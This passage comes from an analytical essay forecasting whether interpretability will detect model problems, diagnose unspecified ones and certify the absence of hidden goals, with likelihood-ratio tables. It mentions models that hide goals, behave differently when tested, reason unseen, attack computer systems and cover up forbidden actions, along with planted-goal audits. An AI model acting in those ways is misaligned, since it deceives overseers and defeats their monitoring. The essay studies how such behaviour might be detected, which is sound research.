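A newer approach does not need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons according to what activates them and what they add to a model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into open models. In part of that work, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. A developer can make this comparison when a fault enters during later training, but may have no clean version to compare if the fault arose in pretraining.

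Together, these results modestly favour claim 1. Researchers have working detectors for at least two kinds of problem, and one intervention corrected a misleading safety test on a commercial model. But they have not shown that detectors work on six kinds of problem in a frontier model when outsiders choose the examples.

### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

The understanding behind these tools has grown more slowly. In 2023 Anthropic forecast that the main obstacle would be engineering, which implied that larger sparse autoencoders would be enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. The autoencoders scaled to frontier models, but their reconstruction errors showed "no signs of going away".

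The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use features to remove knowledge from a model also had poor results. Features did no better than the simple direction that Anthropic's team subtracted from Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, but not when researchers already know what they want to detect. The 2023 forecast therefore looks wrong about sparse autoencoders.

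Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the detour was unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers can study a model's own neurons directly. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign is one pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

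Cammarata attributes the change to better tools, newer models and a different reading of the same evidence. Researchers used to cite an image-recognition neuron that responded to both cats and cars as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron incoherent.

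Cammarata's estimate deserves some weight because he helped produce the older evidence and had long been pessimistic. But he works for a company that sells interpretability, and his figure comes from preliminary audits. It also depends on how weak a response must be for the researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as one job. He warns against relying on a single score. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship, support the general idea and report from a companion study that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

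In November Goodfire's researchers published a follow-up paper with a more objective measure. For each token (a word or word fragment), they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in part of a model and set the others to zero. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. If so few neurons matter much for any one token, people have less to inspect.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Models get cleaner as a proportion and harder to read in total. The result does not test Cammarata's 90 per cent, which is about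 what each neuron does and not how many a model needs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on their private model designs.

Other researchers were much less impressed with the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts, who defended interpretability research in 2025, regards the argument as mostly a guess that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

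Cammarata and Hilton can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons in an open model whose function a person can name, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone understands in the most capable models. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token can form about 41 billion pairs. Researchers could name the function of 90 per cent of those neurons, study four million of the pairs and still have examined only 0.01 per cent of the possible interactions. Hilton did not arrive at his figure this way, and the neurons in many pairs hardly affect each other, but the example shows how much the percentage understood depends on what is being counted.

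The microprocessor study had complete data on every transistor and still did not produce an explanation, which is a reason not to rely on the higher figure. Claim 1 requires building detectors, and a list of neurons and their functions could be very useful for that. For claim 3, a developer would have to understand how the neurons interact, so Hilton's figure is more relevant, even though it is only a rough judgement.

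### Two leading teams change direction

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had largely moved away from its original agenda. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes that agenda as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into parts. Over the preceding year the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and it also does some basic science.

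One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to work out why.

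Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a practical task, such as finding a planted goal, and try the simplest methods first. They cited their disappointment with sparse autoencoders and the problem of self-repair, in which a network compensates for a part that researchers have disabled and so spoils the experiment. They called full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and did not rule out that it would eventually work.

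Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that the field should keep making that bet. Two models can behave identically in every test even if one is honest and the other is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. He thinks a mechanistic explanation makes it much easier to tell them apart. Some of the simpler circuits he cited came from networks trained to have few connections, and Google DeepMind's team sees no signs that such networks will become efficient enough to replace frontier models. Gao's argument is strongest for claim 3, where behavioural tests don't help and a detector for known problems is not enough.

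One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers who judge their work by its expected impact will miss the most important discoveries. The commenter suggested that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. This is a fair point about science in general, but a company that has to decide next month whether to release a model cannot wait for discoveries of that kind.

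The Human Brain Project also changed its aim midway, from simulating a brain towards building infrastructure, and it met the new goal. Under the scoring rules, meeting a revised goal is not evidence of whether the original one was feasible. Cautious readers could see the same pattern in interpretability, with researchers keeping the tools and postponing the explanation.

There is a good case that the interpretability teams were right to change direction. Nanda's team did so because its own experiments showed that simple methods worked better, whereas the Human Brain Project changed course after hundreds of scientists protested and a mediator intervened. Nanda's team also had not promised to reverse-engineer a network by any date, and the new tasks have clear tests of success, which the Human Brain Project's simulations lacked. The change makes claim 1 more likely because more people will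 now work on detection, but it makes claim 3 less likely because two of the best-equipped teams have moved away from the kind of understanding that a certificate would require.

### What happened to the earlier targets

OpenAI set up its superalignment team to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027. It disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups and continued to work on alignment.

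The rule for cancelled brain programmes counts this target as missed, whatever the reason. The miss is weak evidence about whether interpretability works, because the team had less than a quarter of its planned four years. It is better evidence that a company's priorities can change well before a research deadline, a risk that also applies to the forecasts for 2035.

In October 2026, Anthropic retired a goal in its safety roadmap called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that sets out how its models should behave. Interpretability was only one part of that goal. Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, now include evidence from interpretability. It tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. It also checked a sample of its training data against the constitution,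 found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped the routine checks.

Anthropic has not yet replaced the retired goal, and says it needs more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. The goal was a partial success because interpretability did become part of the assessments, though nobody outside the company can tell how much it added. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot carry it out, but this is hard to check when it retires a goal without replacing it.

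This goal is separate from Amodei's 2025 goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic has not withdrawn the 2027 goal.

| Target | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: use interpretability in alignment assessments | 1 October 2026 | In use, but its added value is unmeasured; goal retired |
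| Amodei: detect most model problems | Start or end of 2027 | Open; no qualifying outside test |
| Ho: "figure it all out" | 2028 | Open |

### The final probabilities

The table below gives two likelihood ratios for each kind of new evidence, the sceptic's first and then the optimist's. As before, these ratios are judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
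| How well the tools worked | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Changes of direction | 1 / 1.5 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.5 / 1 |
| No qualifying outside test so far | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All together | 0.4 / 2.1 | 0.7 / 2.4 | 0.25 / 1 |

The first row leaves out anything that merely follows from full access. The optimist had already assumed that trained networks are easier to read than microchips, so Cammarata's essay adds little to the optimist's case. The earlier adjustment already lowered the forecasts to account for models that behave differently in tests, so the results on test awareness should not lower them again. Those results count slightly in favour of claim 1, because researchers detected the problem and partly corrected it.

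The third row matters only for claim 1. Twenty of the 32 months between Amodei's essay and the claim's deadline have passed, and no evaluator appears to have published a qualifying test or a plan for one. There would be perhaps an even chance of seeing neither by now if the claim were going to come true, and we would almost certainly see neither if it were going to fail, so the ratio is about 0.5. One hopeful sign is that Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models, and plans to publish a policy proposal on such arrangements by 15 December 2026. The optimist includes this commitment in the 0.7.

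For claim 2, the optimist sees a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent as a fourfold improvement with more than eight years to go. The sceptic points out that the tool worked on one planted goal, at a layer chosen with prior knowledge.

| Claim | Before new results | Sceptic | Optimist | Final probability | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect most known types of problem by 31 December 2027 | 43% | 10% | 81% | 40% | 10–80% |
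| 2. Diagnose problems nobody specified by 30 April 2035 | 21% | 5% | 66% | 25% | 5–75% |
| 3. Certify that a model has no hidden goal by 31 December 2035 | 3% | 0.2% | 8% | 1% | 0.2–14% |

The final probabilities use the middle ratios, calculated as before and rounded. For claim 1 the middle ratio is √(0.4 × 2.1), or about 0.92, which lowers the odds from 0.75 to 0.69, a probability of 41 per cent. The ranges for claims 2 and 3 extend above the optimist's figures because they also allow for the small number of brain promises. Each upper end starts from the top of the original range, 55 per cent for claim 2 and 25 per cent for claim 3. Its odds are then multiplied by the earlier middle ratio, for the differences between brains and AI models, and by the new one. For claim 2, the result is 1.22 × 1.9 × 1.3, or odds of about 3, a probability of 75 per cent.

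The new results have changed the forecasts much less than the differences between brains and AI models did. For claim 1, the lack of an outside test almost cancels out the effect of good detectors and a favourable change of priorities.

An outside test would change the probability of claim 1 the most. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute reported in mid-2027 that a developer's tools had met the thresholds for three problem types in a frontier model. If that result were five times as likely if the claim comes true as if it doesn't, the probability would rise from 40 to about 77 per cent. If nobody had announced a test by July 2027, a likelihood ratio of 0.3 would reduce the probability from 40 to about 17 per cent.

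For claim 2, the most informative result would come from a blind audit of many different planted goals, with clean models mixed in and no access to the training data. If automated auditors found more than half the goals with few false positives, that result, at a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 25 to 50 per cent. A higher success rate on the 2025 model alone should count for much less, because its planted goal is now public and future auditors may have been trained on text about it.

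Claim 3 depends most on a contest in which one group trains models to hide their goals from a known method and another group uses that method to find every hidden goal. Even a ratio of 5 would raise the probability only from about 1 to 7 per cent, because the developer would still have to persuade the critics on the panel that natural goals resemble the planted ones. A single missed goal would hardly change the forecast, because the probability is already so low.
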